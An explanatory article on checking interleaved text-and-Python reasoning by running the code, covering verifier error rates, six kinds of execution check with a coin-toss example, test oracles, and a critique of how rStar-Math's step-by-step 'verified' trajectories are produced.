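# Code execution as a check on reasoning that mixes text and Python

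## Reasoning in text and Python, and why its training data need checking

In interleaved reasoning, a language model solves problems by alternating written argument with computer code. The model writes some text and then a short program, usually in Python. An interpreter runs the program and returns its output, which the model reads before it continues. Many papers call this tool-integrated reasoning. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, with text for planning and interpretation and code for exact calculation. They also train models on large collections of these solutions, most of them written by other models, and some of the solutions are wrong. Running the code takes little compute and finds some of the wrong solutions, but the interpreter does not check the surrounding text, which limits how many it can find.

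A trajectory is one complete attempt at a problem, with its text, code and interpreter output. Take the problem "A fair coin is tossed 5 times. What is the probability of at most 2 heads?" A short trajectory opens with a sentence of text:

> There are 2^5 = 32 equally likely sequences, and the number with at most 2 heads is the sum of C(5,k) for k = 0 to 2.

The model then writes code for the sum:

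```python
from math import comb
print(sum(comb(5, k) for k in range(3)))
```

The interpreter returns:

```
16
```

The model reads this and concludes:

> The probability is 16/32 = 1/2.

C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the five tosses land heads, so the sum is 1 + 5 + 10. The text sets up the count correctly, the code computes what the text describes, and the conclusion uses the output correctly. But the interpreter supplied only the number 16. The model supplied the 32, the choice of which terms to add, and the final division, and the code could have run without an error even if any of these had been wrong.

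Longer trajectories repeat the cycle. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, write a trajectory as

τ = r₁ a₁ o₁ … rₙ₋₁ aₙ₋₁ oₙ₋₁ rₙ

where each r is a piece of text, each a is a program and each o is the output of that program. In every round the model receives the problem together with everything produced so far, and writes the next piece of text. If that text contains a final answer, the loop stops. Otherwise the model writes a program, the interpreter runs it, and the output joins the record. Gou and colleagues allowed three rounds. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, allow up to 128 calls to the interpreter, and their sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) keeps variables from one call to the next.

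### From single programs to alternating text and code

The practice grew out of two papers from November 2022. At the time, models usually solved problems by chain-of-thought prompting, writing out their steps in words and doing the arithmetic themselves. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) instead showed a model a few worked examples written as programs, had it write a program for the new problem, and left the calculation to Python. With the same model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 65.6% to 72.0%. The gap was much wider on a version with numbers of up to seven digits, where the program method scored 61.2% and chain of thought 23.1%.

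Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed the same division of labour and examined 198 failures on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program gave its variables the wrong values, in 33% it combined the values wrongly, and in 15% it did both. In the remaining 5% they thought the answer was correct. None of the errors were in calculation. They arose in translating the question into code, and the interpreter doesn't catch such errors because, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it will execute a program that formulates the problem wrongly.

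Both methods normally ran the program once, after the model had finished writing it. In PAL, any accompanying text took the form of comments, which Python skips. Gao and colleagues mentioned that one could run the code piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but they chose not to for simplicity. Running code this way became standard in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 Code Interpreter alternated text with Python, and *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (2023) reported that it scored 69.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 42.2% for plain GPT-4. Gou and colleagues, and Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *MathCoder*, then trained open models to work the same way. Wang and colleagues excluded the interpreter's output from the training loss, so their models learned to write text and code but not to predict what Python would print.

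The text contributes to accuracy. When Gou and colleagues removed it from the training data of their 7-billion-parameter code model, accuracy on MATH fell from 44.6% to 36.8%. *MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how text can help. Changing the numbers in a word problem had made it impossible, and a code-only solution returned a negative number of cups. A ToRA model also got the negative number, but dropped the minus sign in its final sentence. The MARIO model wrote that a negative number of cups makes no sense. No interpreter could have caught the missing minus sign, because the error occurred after the code had finished.

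### What checked solutions are good for

The most common use is fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on example solutions. Developers usually gather the examples by rejection sampling, in which they sample many solutions and keep only those that pass a check. Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, and sampled up to ten more solutions where the first attempt failed. They discarded solutions with tool errors or wrong answers. The remaining solutions, about 16,000, covered 98.2% of the GSM8K problems and 83.1% of the MATH problems.

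Collections have since grown much larger. In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) released 7.5 million solutions, about 3.9 million of which use Python. They kept a solution only if it reached the reference answer, which is stored with the problem and treated as correct. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) used the same kind of filter to get 55,600 training trajectories from 100,000 problems attempted with six tools. Some filters have little to do with reasoning. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) produces Python trajectories automatically and removes those that are incomplete or contain plotting code.

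Solutions that fail a check can also be useful for training. A preference pair is two trajectories for the same problem, one marked as better. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to write the better kind and less likely to write the worse. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) starts from 20,000 tool-using trajectories, repairs faulty ones, and pairs 7,178 repaired trajectories with the originals, which makes the data suitable for this training.

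In reinforcement learning the check moves inside the training process. The policy model, which is the model in training, writes trajectories; each one earns a numerical reward; and training adjusts the model so that trajectories with high rewards become more likely. Cheng and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a problem, y for a trajectory the model writes for that problem, and E for the average over problems and attempts. The reward r(x, y) is given only when the trajectory is complete. Every new attempt therefore needs checking before training can continue, whereas a fine-tuning set needs checking only once.

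People cannot grade solutions by hand on this scale. In *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), grading 200 solutions step by step took more than 500 hours of expert labour, or about two and a half hours each. At that rate, grading the Python solutions in Nemotron-Math would take nearly ten million hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the *Hard2Verify* problems were olympiad-level and each solution went through several rounds of review. But even at one minute per solution, grading them would take 65,000 hours, more than thirty years of full-time work for one person. Smaller projects have the same problem. Liao and colleagues reviewed by hand about 100 GSM8K problems on which the model's answer and the stored answer disagreed. They decided against writing solutions for the 1,208 MATH problems still unsolved at that stage, citing the expertise and budget required, and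 corrected only the easy errors.

### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier accepts, rejects or scores a step or a solution. It may be a person, a rule, a program or another model. A false accept is wrong reasoning that the verifier passes, and a false reject is sound reasoning that it refuses. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. The counts below are invented, for a verifier that has judged 1,000 trajectories.

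| | Sound reasoning | Wrong reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 450 | 150 (false accepts) | 600 |
| Refused | 50 (false rejects) | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that are sound, here 450/600 = 75%. Recall is the share of sound trajectories that the verifier accepts, here 450/500 = 90%. Precision matters for fine-tuning because the model will imitate the accepted trajectories, and in this example a quarter of them are unsound. Low recall wastes sound trajectories, which may be tolerable when samples are easy to generate, but it can also distort the data if the rejected ones come mostly from hard problems or use unusual methods.

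Precision depends on both the trajectories and the verifier. Suppose the same verifier, still accepting 90% of sound reasoning and 30% of wrong reasoning, is applied to 100 sound and 900 wrong trajectories from a much weaker model. It accepts 90 of the sound trajectories and 270 of the wrong ones, so precision falls to 25%. Precision measured on one model's solutions may therefore be a poor guide to precision on another's.

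Pandit and colleagues use measures that avoid this difficulty. They take the true positive rate, which is the same thing as recall, and the true negative rate, the share of wrong reasoning that the verifier refuses (350/500 = 70% in the table). They then combine the two in what they call the balanced F1 score:

2 × 0.90 × 0.70 / (0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 0.79

The ordinary F1 score uses precision instead of the true negative rate and is about 0.82 here. The two are easy to confuse because some benchmarks report the balanced version as "F1".

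### Judging the answer and judging the steps

Interpreting these figures requires knowing what the verifier judges. An outcome judgement assesses the final result, typically by answer match, which checks whether a solution's final answer equals the reference answer. A process judgement assesses each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two as ways of training models on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

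One model in the study was trained on its own samples that reached the right final answer, and another on solutions written by people. With majority voting over 96 samples, their final-answer errors were nearly the same, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Trace error was 19.8% for the model trained on its own samples and 11.4% for the other. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. If both raters had to find a mistake, the figures fell to 7.9% and 4.8%, and if one was enough, they rose to 31.7% and 18.0%. These were also text solutions, without Python. Still, answer match cannot detect a difference in trace error, because it checks only the final answer.

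Tool-using trajectories show a similar pattern. Of the 20,000 in *Guided by Trajectories*, 8,413 reached the right answer, but 2,475 of those (about 29%) were still rated low quality. This suggests that a correct answer does not reliably indicate a good trajectory. However, a low-quality trajectory need not contain a false step, so 29% is not a false-accept rate.

Grading a solution step by step requires a rule for the steps that follow a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues also fail any step that derives from an earlier error, and they count a solution as correct only if every step is correct. Under these rules, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models they graded, got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions fully correct.

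### Execution checks and learned verifiers

An execution check is a verdict computed from running code, such as "the program raised no error" or "the output equals the reference answer". It takes little compute, and for a deterministic program it gives the same verdict every time. A learned verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge reasoning. Reward models, which score solutions or steps, are learned verifiers. A learned verifier can assess the text as well as the code, but its verdict is a prediction and may be wrong.

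In practice the two kinds mix, most often in answer matching. Du and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a solution's final answer agreed with the reference answer, since the same quantity can be written in many ways. They also took some reference answers from models, using the majority vote of 16 model solutions when the source forum gave no answer or when all 16 contradicted the forum's answer. Wang and colleagues had no reference answers for their newly generated problems, and kept solutions only when three samples agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a match with an independently known answer, because samples from one model can contain the same mistake.

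Cheng and colleagues give an example of code that ran without errors but returned a wrong answer. A model was counting arrangements up to symmetry, and its written derivation ended in 2420/32 = 75.625, which is impossible for a count. The program it then wrote as a final check repeated the derivation's faulty assumptions and silently rounded the result down to a plausible 75. The correct answer was 88. Checking only for execution errors would not filter out this trajectory, while matching the final answer would, but only because the correct answer was already known.

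## What a successful run does and does not establish

The program that printed 75 passes one execution check and fails another, so when developers describe a dataset as verified by execution, it matters which check they ran. The checks are easiest to compare on one program. Here is the coin solution again, rewritten to compute the probability of at most k heads in n tosses, with its inputs on a separate line:

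```python
from math import comb

def f(n, k):
    return sum(comb(n, i) for i in range(k + 1)) / 2**n

input = {"n": 5, "k": 2}
output = f(**input)
print(output)
```

It prints 0.5.

### Six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest

1. The code parses. Python can read it as a program, with every bracket closed and every line properly indented. Nothing has run yet.
2. The code runs without an exception and finishes within a time limit. An exception is the error Python raises when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as a call to a function that does not exist.
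3. The code passes structural tests, which are rules about its form. A rule might set a minimum length, or require the program to use every input it declares.
4. The output equals the reference answer, here 1/2.
5. A stated property holds. Someone who does not know the answer may still know a fact that every correct program must satisfy. For the coin, f(5, 1) + f(5, 3) must equal 1. The first term is the chance of at most 1 head. The second is the chance of at most 3 heads, which for a fair coin equals the chance of at most 3 tails, and that is the same event as at least 2 heads.
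6. The result stays right when the inputs change. With n = 6 the program should return 11/32, because 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 of the 64 sequences have at most 2 heads.

Checks further down the list require more knowledge of the problem. Parsing and running require none, answer match requires one known answer, and the last check requires a known answer for every new set of inputs. The order is only rough, though. The program `print(0.5)` matches the reference answer but would fail most structural tests. A property can also be too weak to be useful, since nearly every wrong answer to the coin problem lies between 0 and 1.

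Some systems check little more than whether the code is valid. In *CRAFTQA* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes Python to answer questions about tables and knowledge graphs. An interpreter tests whether each block of code is valid, and the model rewrites any invalid block, up to a limit of three attempts. If every attempt fails, the system keeps the last one, so what the paper calls verified code can include code that failed verification.

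### Two filters in practice

*Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning* (Lin, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called Caco that combines several of the checks. A model trained on existing solutions writes new programs, and a second model invents a word problem to fit each program, then solves it in words. The code serves as a filter, and only the problems and written solutions go into the training set.

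Each program must run without an error, finish within 10 seconds, and have at least six lines that are not comments. The filter also examines the program's syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together, and rejects any program that declares an input but never uses it. Where a reference answer exists, the output must match it exactly. The coin program above passes all of these tests, with exactly six non-comment lines.

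Newly invented programs have no reference answer, so Lin and colleagues did not check outputs against one at that stage. Of about 5.3 million programs, 4.6 million (87%) ran and passed the structural tests. The researchers then kept only the examples in which the written solution's answer equaled the program's output and a language model judged that the solution and the code followed the same logic. About 1.3 million remained, so these two comparisons removed roughly 70% of the examples that had passed. This suggests that a clean run had established little, although a mismatch can also come from a badly worded problem or a mistake in the written solution rather than a faulty program.

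The paper's own measurements do not support its description of the resulting answers as "guaranteed to be correct". Lin and colleagues had a language model judge 100,000 examples produced with verification and 100,000 produced without it. The model rated 93,000 answers correct in the verified set and 88,000 in the other. Verification helped, but by this count 7% of the verified answers were still wrong. The same model had also compared the logic, so the 7% is uncertain.

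In *Executable Functional Abstractions*, Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) turn a competition problem into a program that can generate variants of the problem and solve them. They require a candidate program to do more than run without errors. It must also contain the required functions, its randomly drawn inputs must vary, and the same inputs must always give equivalent answers. Given the original inputs, it must reproduce the original problem and answer.

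These tests change the inputs but do not check whether the new answers are right, and the paper prints two flawed programs as having passed. One simplifies (9 × 10⁸) ÷ (3 × 10³) and correctly returns 300000, but it cuts every result down to a whole number. For (9 × 10³) ÷ (3 × 10⁸), which is within the range it draws from, it would return 0 instead of 0.00003. The other handles a problem whose answer is the pair (1/6, 1/6). It declares that pair as its inputs and returns them as its answer, without doing any mathematics. It passes every test because new inputs give new outputs, the same inputs give the same outputs, and the original inputs give the original answer. Caco's rule about unused inputs would not reject it either, because it uses both inputs.

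Many of the other programs must be better than these. A model's success rate on problems it usually failed rose from 15.7% to 38.7% when Khan and colleagues showed it one solved variant of each problem. Still, the sixth check is only as reliable as the independent answers it uses.

### "No crash" as a test oracle

Software testers faced the same difficulty long before language models wrote code. They use the term test oracle for a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect program behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collected 694 publications on oracles and related subjects. It defines an oracle's quality by comparison with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour (no false accepts) and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour (no false rejects). In general, no oracle can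 be both.

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal description of what the program should do. A derived oracle uses another source, such as an earlier version of the program or a second program written independently. An implicit oracle uses only general knowledge about software, such as that a crash nearly always means something has gone wrong, so testers can apply it to almost any program.

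Checking only that code runs without an error is an implicit oracle, the weakest kind because it doesn't specify what the output should be. A clean run is therefore poor evidence that the output is right, although a crash is good evidence of a fault. Testers partly compensate by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of random inputs and looking for crashes. Code in a trajectory, however, usually runs only once, on inputs the model chose.

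The property in the coin example is a derived oracle. Barr and colleagues call a relation between several runs of the same program a metamorphic relation. Their example is a program that computes the exponential function. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, the outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either correct value.

In ordinary testing, the tester usually has some idea, from outside the program, of what it is for. But when a model interleaves text and code, it writes the description as well as the program, so the description needs checking too. An oracle that tests only the program's behaviour cannot check the description.

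### What "the code ran, so the step is valid" assumes

It is tempting to go from a clean run to a valid step, and training methods such as rStar-Math, which discards steps whose code fails, make the question a practical one. The inference needs three premises that usually go unstated:

- The code expresses the step. It does what the accompanying text describes.
- The code computes what the model intended, which is the quantity the solution needs at that point.
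- The earlier steps were right, including the reading of the problem.

If all three hold, a clean run is a good reason to accept a calculation, but the run doesn't test any of them. Faulty solutions to the coin problem show how each can fail.

A run catches some faults, such as a misspelled function name. If the model types `cmob` where it means `comb`, the code parses because `cmob` is a valid name, but Python finds no function called `cmob` and raises an exception before the inference starts.

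Now suppose the model misreads the question and writes, "We need the probability of at least 2 heads." Its code adds up the sequences with 2, 3, 4 and 5 heads, which gives 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 26, and prints 26/32 = 13/16. The code correctly computes what the text describes, but the text describes the wrong problem. Answer match rejects the solution because 13/16 is not 1/2. The property also rejects it, without needing the reference answer, because the program gives 31/32 for k = 1 and 16/32 for k = 3, and these do not add up to 1.

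A false starting point may even be part of the problem itself. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines VarBench, a method that makes new versions of benchmark problems and computes their answers with generated programs. One of the failures it describes is a problem that begins "A week has 8 days" and asks for the number of hours in a week. A program can multiply 8 by 24 and return 192 without error. In the paper's evaluation, 87.4% of VarBench's answers were correct for problems based on MATH and 95.1% for those based on GSM8K. Answer match would therefore also give some wrong verdicts if these answers were used as the reference.

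The next solution is a spurious program, one that returns the right answer for a wrong reason. The text reads, "The coin is fair, so the probability is 1/2," and the function contains only `return 1/2`. The code matches the text, but it computes the chance of heads on a single toss instead of the chance of at most 2 heads in 5. Both happen to be 1/2. With 6 tosses, the correct answer is 11/32, but the program still returns 1/2.

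Caco's rule about unused inputs would reject this version, since the function ignores both n and k. A slightly more elaborate mistake passes the rule. It reasons that the number of heads can be any of six values, from 0 to 5, and that three of them are at most 2, so the probability is 3/6. The matching code is `return (k + 1) / (n + 1)`. The argument is wrong because the six values are not equally likely, since one sequence has no heads and ten have two. Yet the program uses every input, matches the reference answer, and satisfies the property, since 2/6 + 4/6 = 1. Only the change to 6 tosses exposes the error, because the program then returns 3/7. Testing a different property, such as that the chance of at most 2 heads in 10 tosses is below 1/10, would also have exposed it, since the program gives 3/11.

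In the last faulty solution, the text reads, "We add the sequences with 0 or 1 heads," which would give a probability of 6/32 = 3/16. The code is the correct program from the start of the section, which adds the sequences with 0, 1 or 2 heads. It prints 0.5, and the model correctly concludes that the answer is 1/2. The solution violates text-code correspondence, the requirement that the code compute what the text describes. No execution check can detect this on any input, because the program is correct. A model fine-tuned on this trajectory would still learn from the false sentence.

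Poor correspondence between text and code is sometimes easier to detect. An appendix to the Caco paper prints a problem about counting the subsequences of a three-element list above a program about a snail climbing out of a well. This is probably a copying error, because the program is the worked example from one of the paper's prompts. With its brackets corrected, the program runs and prints 18, but the answer to the subsequence problem is 8, so comparing the answers would have caught the mismatch. In the coin solution, the code and the final answer agree, so a checker has to read the text to find the fault.

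### Sound reasoning that fails the checks

Execution checks also reject some correct reasoning. If the model leaves out the line `from math import comb`, a fresh interpreter raises the same kind of exception as for the misspelt function, although the mathematics is correct. In a sandbox that keeps its state between calls, the same code would run if an earlier call had imported the function. Whether such a rejection counts as an error depends on the check's purpose. A developer who wants the model to imitate working code has good reason to reject the trajectory, but the failure is not evidence against the argument in the text.

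Time limits can also cause a sound method to fail. The coin problem can be solved by listing every sequence and counting those with at most 2 heads. With 5 tosses there are 32 sequences, and the program finishes at once. With 40 there are about 1.1 trillion, and at ten million a second the count would take more than 30 hours. A 10-second limit rejects the second run even though the method is the same. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a timeout can come from heavy computation or from a logical error such as an endless loop, so the timeout alone does not reveal the cause.

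When Shang and colleagues trained two models with a reward based only on the final answer, about 10% of one model's tool calls and 15% of the other's produced errors in trajectories that reached the right answer. If each trajectory made three calls, each with an independent 10% chance of error, a rule that rejected any trajectory containing an error would discard 27% of those with right answers. Some of the discarded reasoning would be unsound, but in other cases the model would have read the error message, fixed the code and continued correctly. Shang and colleagues still prefer cleaner trajectories for training, because a model rewarded despite failed calls learns to treat them as acceptable.

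Structural tests can also reject correct solutions. The original two-line coin program is correct but shorter than Caco's six-line minimum. The rule about unused inputs can reject a solution whose reasoning is sound. With 5 tosses, either heads or tails must come up at most twice, but not both, and the two cases are equally likely by symmetry, so the answer is 1/2. A model that gives this argument can reasonably write `return 1/2`, the same code that accompanied "the coin is fair". The structural test rejects both solutions, although the first is sound and they differ only in their text. Changing the problem to 6 tosses also rejects both, because three heads and three tails are then possible and the symmetry argument no longer gives 1/2.

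The table shows the result of each check on these solutions. The structural test is the rule about unused inputs, the property is f(5, 1) + f(5, 3) = 1, and the changed input is 6 tosses. A dash means the program returned no output to check.

| Solution | Parses | Runs in time | Structural test | Answer match | Property | Changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty: misspelt function | pass | reject | pass | – | – | – |
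| Faulty: "at least 2" for "at most 2" | pass | pass | pass | reject | reject | reject |
| Faulty: "the coin is fair, so 1/2" | pass | pass | reject | pass | pass | reject |
| Faulty: three of six values, so 3/6 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | reject |
| Faulty: text has "0 or 1 heads", code sums 0 to 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Sound: missing import | pass | reject | pass | – | – | – |
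| Sound: lists every sequence, 40 tosses | pass | reject | pass | – | – | – |
| Sound: symmetry argument, code returns 1/2 | pass | pass | reject | pass | pass | reject |

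## Rejecting steps whose code fails: rStar-Math

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, applied the clean-run check to single steps instead of whole programs. Their system, developed at Microsoft Research Asia, builds a solution step by step, runs each step's code as soon as the model writes it, and drops the step if Python raises an error. They call the results "step-by-step verified reasoning trajectories" and used them to train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The system also compares final answers with reference answers and trains a verifier, so it isn't immediately clear how much of the verification comes from running the code.

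### Searching over steps

Each solution is a Python program with its reasoning in the comments. A step is usually a comment followed by a few lines of code, and a marker shows where it ends. The model is prompted to print the final answer in the last step. In the published examples nothing is printed before that, so this is a minimal form of interleaved reasoning in which the model doesn't see intermediate results.

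To find good solutions, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The problem is the root of the tree, every node below it is a possible step, and a path from the root to a final answer is a trajectory. A rollout is one pass from the root to a final answer. At each point along the way, the system does the following:

1. The policy model writes several candidates for the next step, eight by default.
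2. The system joins each candidate to the code of all earlier steps and runs the resulting program.
3. It drops every candidate whose program fails.
4. It chooses one of the survivors by a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees).

The formula is

UCT(s) = Q(s) + c √(ln N_parent / N(s)), where Q(s) = q(s) / N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of rollouts that have passed through step s, and N_parent is the number for the step before it. The system adds 1 to the total q(s) of every step on a rollout's path if the rollout reaches the reference answer, and subtracts 1 if it ends in a wrong answer. The step value Q(s) is therefore an average result between −1 and 1. The second term is large for steps that have rarely been tried, which keeps the search from settling on one path too early. The constant c, set to 2, controls the weight of this term. In a public discussion of *rStar-Math*,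 its developers confirmed that the updates happen only at the end of a path, which can have up to 16 steps. The default is 16 rollouts per problem.

Take the coin problem again, and suppose a first step has imported `comb`. The policy model offers three candidates for the second step:

```python
# Candidate A: add the sequences with 0, 1 or 2 heads
ways = comb(5, 0) + comb(5, 1) + comb(5, 2)

# Candidate B: add the sequences with 2 or more heads
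ways = comb(5, 2) + comb(5, 3) + comb(5, 4) + comb(5, 5)

# Candidate C: add the sequences with 0, 1 or 2 heads
ways = cmob(5, 0) + cmob(5, 1) + cmob(5, 2)
```

The system drops C for its misspelt function name, although its comment describes the same correct idea as A's. B misreads the question but runs, so it stays. Suppose that each path needs only one more step, which divides `ways` by some number and prints the result. The first four rollouts might go like this:

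| Rollout | Path | Printed answer | Result | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then divide by 32 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | B, then divide by 32 | 0.8125 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | A, then divide by 6 | 2.67 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A, then divide by 32 | 0.5 | +1 | 1/3 | −1 |

The search tries unvisited steps first, so it begins by trying A and B once each. Before the third rollout, A scores 1 + 2√(ln 2 / 1) ≈ 2.67 and B scores −1 + 2√(ln 2 / 1) ≈ 0.67, so the search returns to A. This time the continuation divides by the 6 possible numbers of heads instead of the 32 sequences. A's value falls to 0 even though A is correct, because a step's value depends on what the model does afterwards. Before the fourth rollout, A scores 1.48 and B scores 1.10, so the search chooses A again. If every later path through A gives the right answer, the search keeps choosing A until the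 ninth rollout, when it switches to B because B scores 1.88 and A scores 1.80.

### The process preference model

The step values also provide training data for a verifier, which Guan and colleagues call a process preference model. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned policy model, but a layer that outputs one score between −1 and 1 replaces the part that predicts the next word. Its input is the problem and the solution up to a given step, including the comments, which the interpreter ignores.

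Other developers had trained process reward models to predict step values or similar Monte Carlo labels directly. Guan and colleagues considered the values too noisy for that. They thought the values could separate good steps from bad ones but not measure precisely how good a step is, and that even human experts find it hard to rank several correct steps. They therefore used the values only to pair good steps with bad ones. For each step, they took the two highest-valued and two lowest-valued candidates that followed the same earlier steps. The high-valued candidates had to lead to a right final answer and the low-valued ones to a wrong answer. In the coin example, A and B would form such a pair. For the final step, they compared whole trajectories without requiring the same earlier steps, because identical reasoning rarely ends in two different answers.

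The model trains on these pairs with a ranking loss:

L = −¼ E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Here r is the model's score, x the problem, y⁺ the solution up to the better step and y⁻ the solution up to the worse one. E is the average over the training data, and the factor is ¼ because two good and two bad candidates make four pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the model gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of −0.2, the difference is 0.8 and the pair contributes −log σ(0.8) ≈ 0.37 before multiplying by ¼. If the scores are swapped, it contributes 1.17. Training thus pushes the better step's score above the worse one's, regardless of the exact sizes of the original step values.

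The preference model's input includes comments, but its training data doesn't label them as true or false. The training pairs are based on final answers, so a step with a false comment above correct code can still be the preferred one in a pair. The model's score is also not a probability that a step is correct. In one of the paper's examples, a first step that correctly writes down the coordinates of five points gets −0.77.

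### Four rounds of training

Guan and colleagues assembled 747,000 problems with reference answers, mostly from the public collections NuminaMath and MetaMath. They also had GPT-4 write new competition problems and ten solutions to each, and kept a problem if at least three of its solutions agreed.

In each round, the developers ran the search on these problems and fine-tuned a new policy model on two trajectories per solved problem, the two with the highest average step value among those that reached the reference answer. They started from the same base model each time, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rather than from the previous round's model. They also trained a new preference model in each round. From the third round on, the preference model gave each new step a starting value, which later rollouts adjusted.

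| Round | Model that wrote the steps | Problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | New policy model on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 236 billion parameters | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% |
| 2 | 7-billion-parameter policy model from round 1 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% |
| 3 | policy model from round 2 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% |
| 4 | policy model from round 3 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% |

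The base model scored 58.8% on MATH. The solutions for the first round came from a model more than thirty times as large, so Guan and colleagues' claim to have avoided distillation from superior models, meaning training on a stronger model's solutions, needs qualification. Their final policy model scored 78.4% on MATH, ahead of the larger model's 75.3%.

Part of the gain in the fourth round came from more attempts. If 16 rollouts did not solve a problem, the developers ran 64 more, and went up to 128 if necessary. The extra rollouts help solve harder problems, but they also give faulty reasoning more chances to reach the reference answer. If each rollout independently had a 1% chance of reaching that answer through faulty reasoning, the chance of this happening at least once would be 15% after 16 rollouts and 72% after 128.

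### How much of the gain comes from execution

To test the quality of their data, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of solutions written by their own models. For the first set, they drew correct solutions at random from the round-3 policy model. For the second, they sampled 32 solutions per problem from the same model and ranked them with an outcome reward model. Both sets contained two correct solutions per problem. The third set came from the full method in round 4. The table gives accuracy in percent. AIME and AMC are US school competitions.

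| Training data | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 72.4 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 73.4 | 13.3 | 47.5 |
| Full method | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.5 |

The full method has a clear lead on MATH. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so its scores correspond to three, four and eight problems solved. On AMC the full method did no better than rejection sampling, and training on NuminaMath-CoT, a public set of GPT-4 solutions, did slightly better than both, at 50.0%. The version of this base model fine-tuned by Qwen's own developers did better than the full method on MATH, at 82.6%, and on AMC, at 62.5%, but scored only 6.0% on AIME.

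Guan and colleagues credit the gain mainly to the denser verification their search provides. But the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from running the code. The policy model behind all three sets already wrote its solutions in Python, and the full method adds tree search, selection by step value and guidance from the preference model along with the execution filter. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a search with only the execution filter switched off.

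The filter also probably has little direct effect on the finished data. Python stops at the first unhandled error, so a program that prints its answer has run all its earlier steps. Nearly all the correct solutions in the random sample should therefore pass the execution filter too. The exceptions would be solutions in which the code failed but the model still wrote the right answer.

The filter could still help the search a lot. If each step had a 5% chance of containing an error that stops the program, about 40% of ten-step solutions would break before the end. Dropping a broken step immediately leaves more rollouts for paths that can still reach an answer, which matters most on hard problems, where right answers are rare. The filter would then save compute and help cover more problems, but improve the reasoning in the training set only indirectly.

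The paper's second comparison concerns the learned verifier. All three rows use the final policy model, which scored 78.4%, 26.7% and 47.5% on the same tests without search.

| Learned verifier | How it is used | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | picks the best of several complete solutions | 82.6 | 26.7 | 65.0 |
| Model trained to predict step values | guides the tree search | 88.2 | 46.7 | 85.0 |
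| Process preference model | guides the tree search | 89.4 | 50.0 | 87.5 |

The outcome reward model was used without tree search, so its lower scores may reflect the missing search as much as the quality of the verifier. The other two rows differ only in how the verifier was trained. Training it to rank pairs instead of predicting values raised the MATH score by 1.2 points and led to one more solved AIME problem.

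Another experiment gives better evidence that the preference model matters. Guan and colleagues kept the policy model from round 1 and changed only the preference model. The system scored 75.2% on MATH with the preference model from round 1 and 87.0% with the one from round 4. Voting may also account for some of the headline scores. In the paper, Guan and colleagues describe taking the answer from the single highest-scoring trajectory, but in the notes to their released code they describe a majority vote among the highest-scoring trajectories.

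### What "verified" covers

In rStar-Math, the reasoning for each step is in the code comments, so the step runs the same way whether its reasoning is true, false or missing. Guan and colleagues nevertheless say that their method ensures that the trajectories "consist of correct, high-quality intermediate steps", and a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), repeats that the system's reasoning steps are "verified through code execution".

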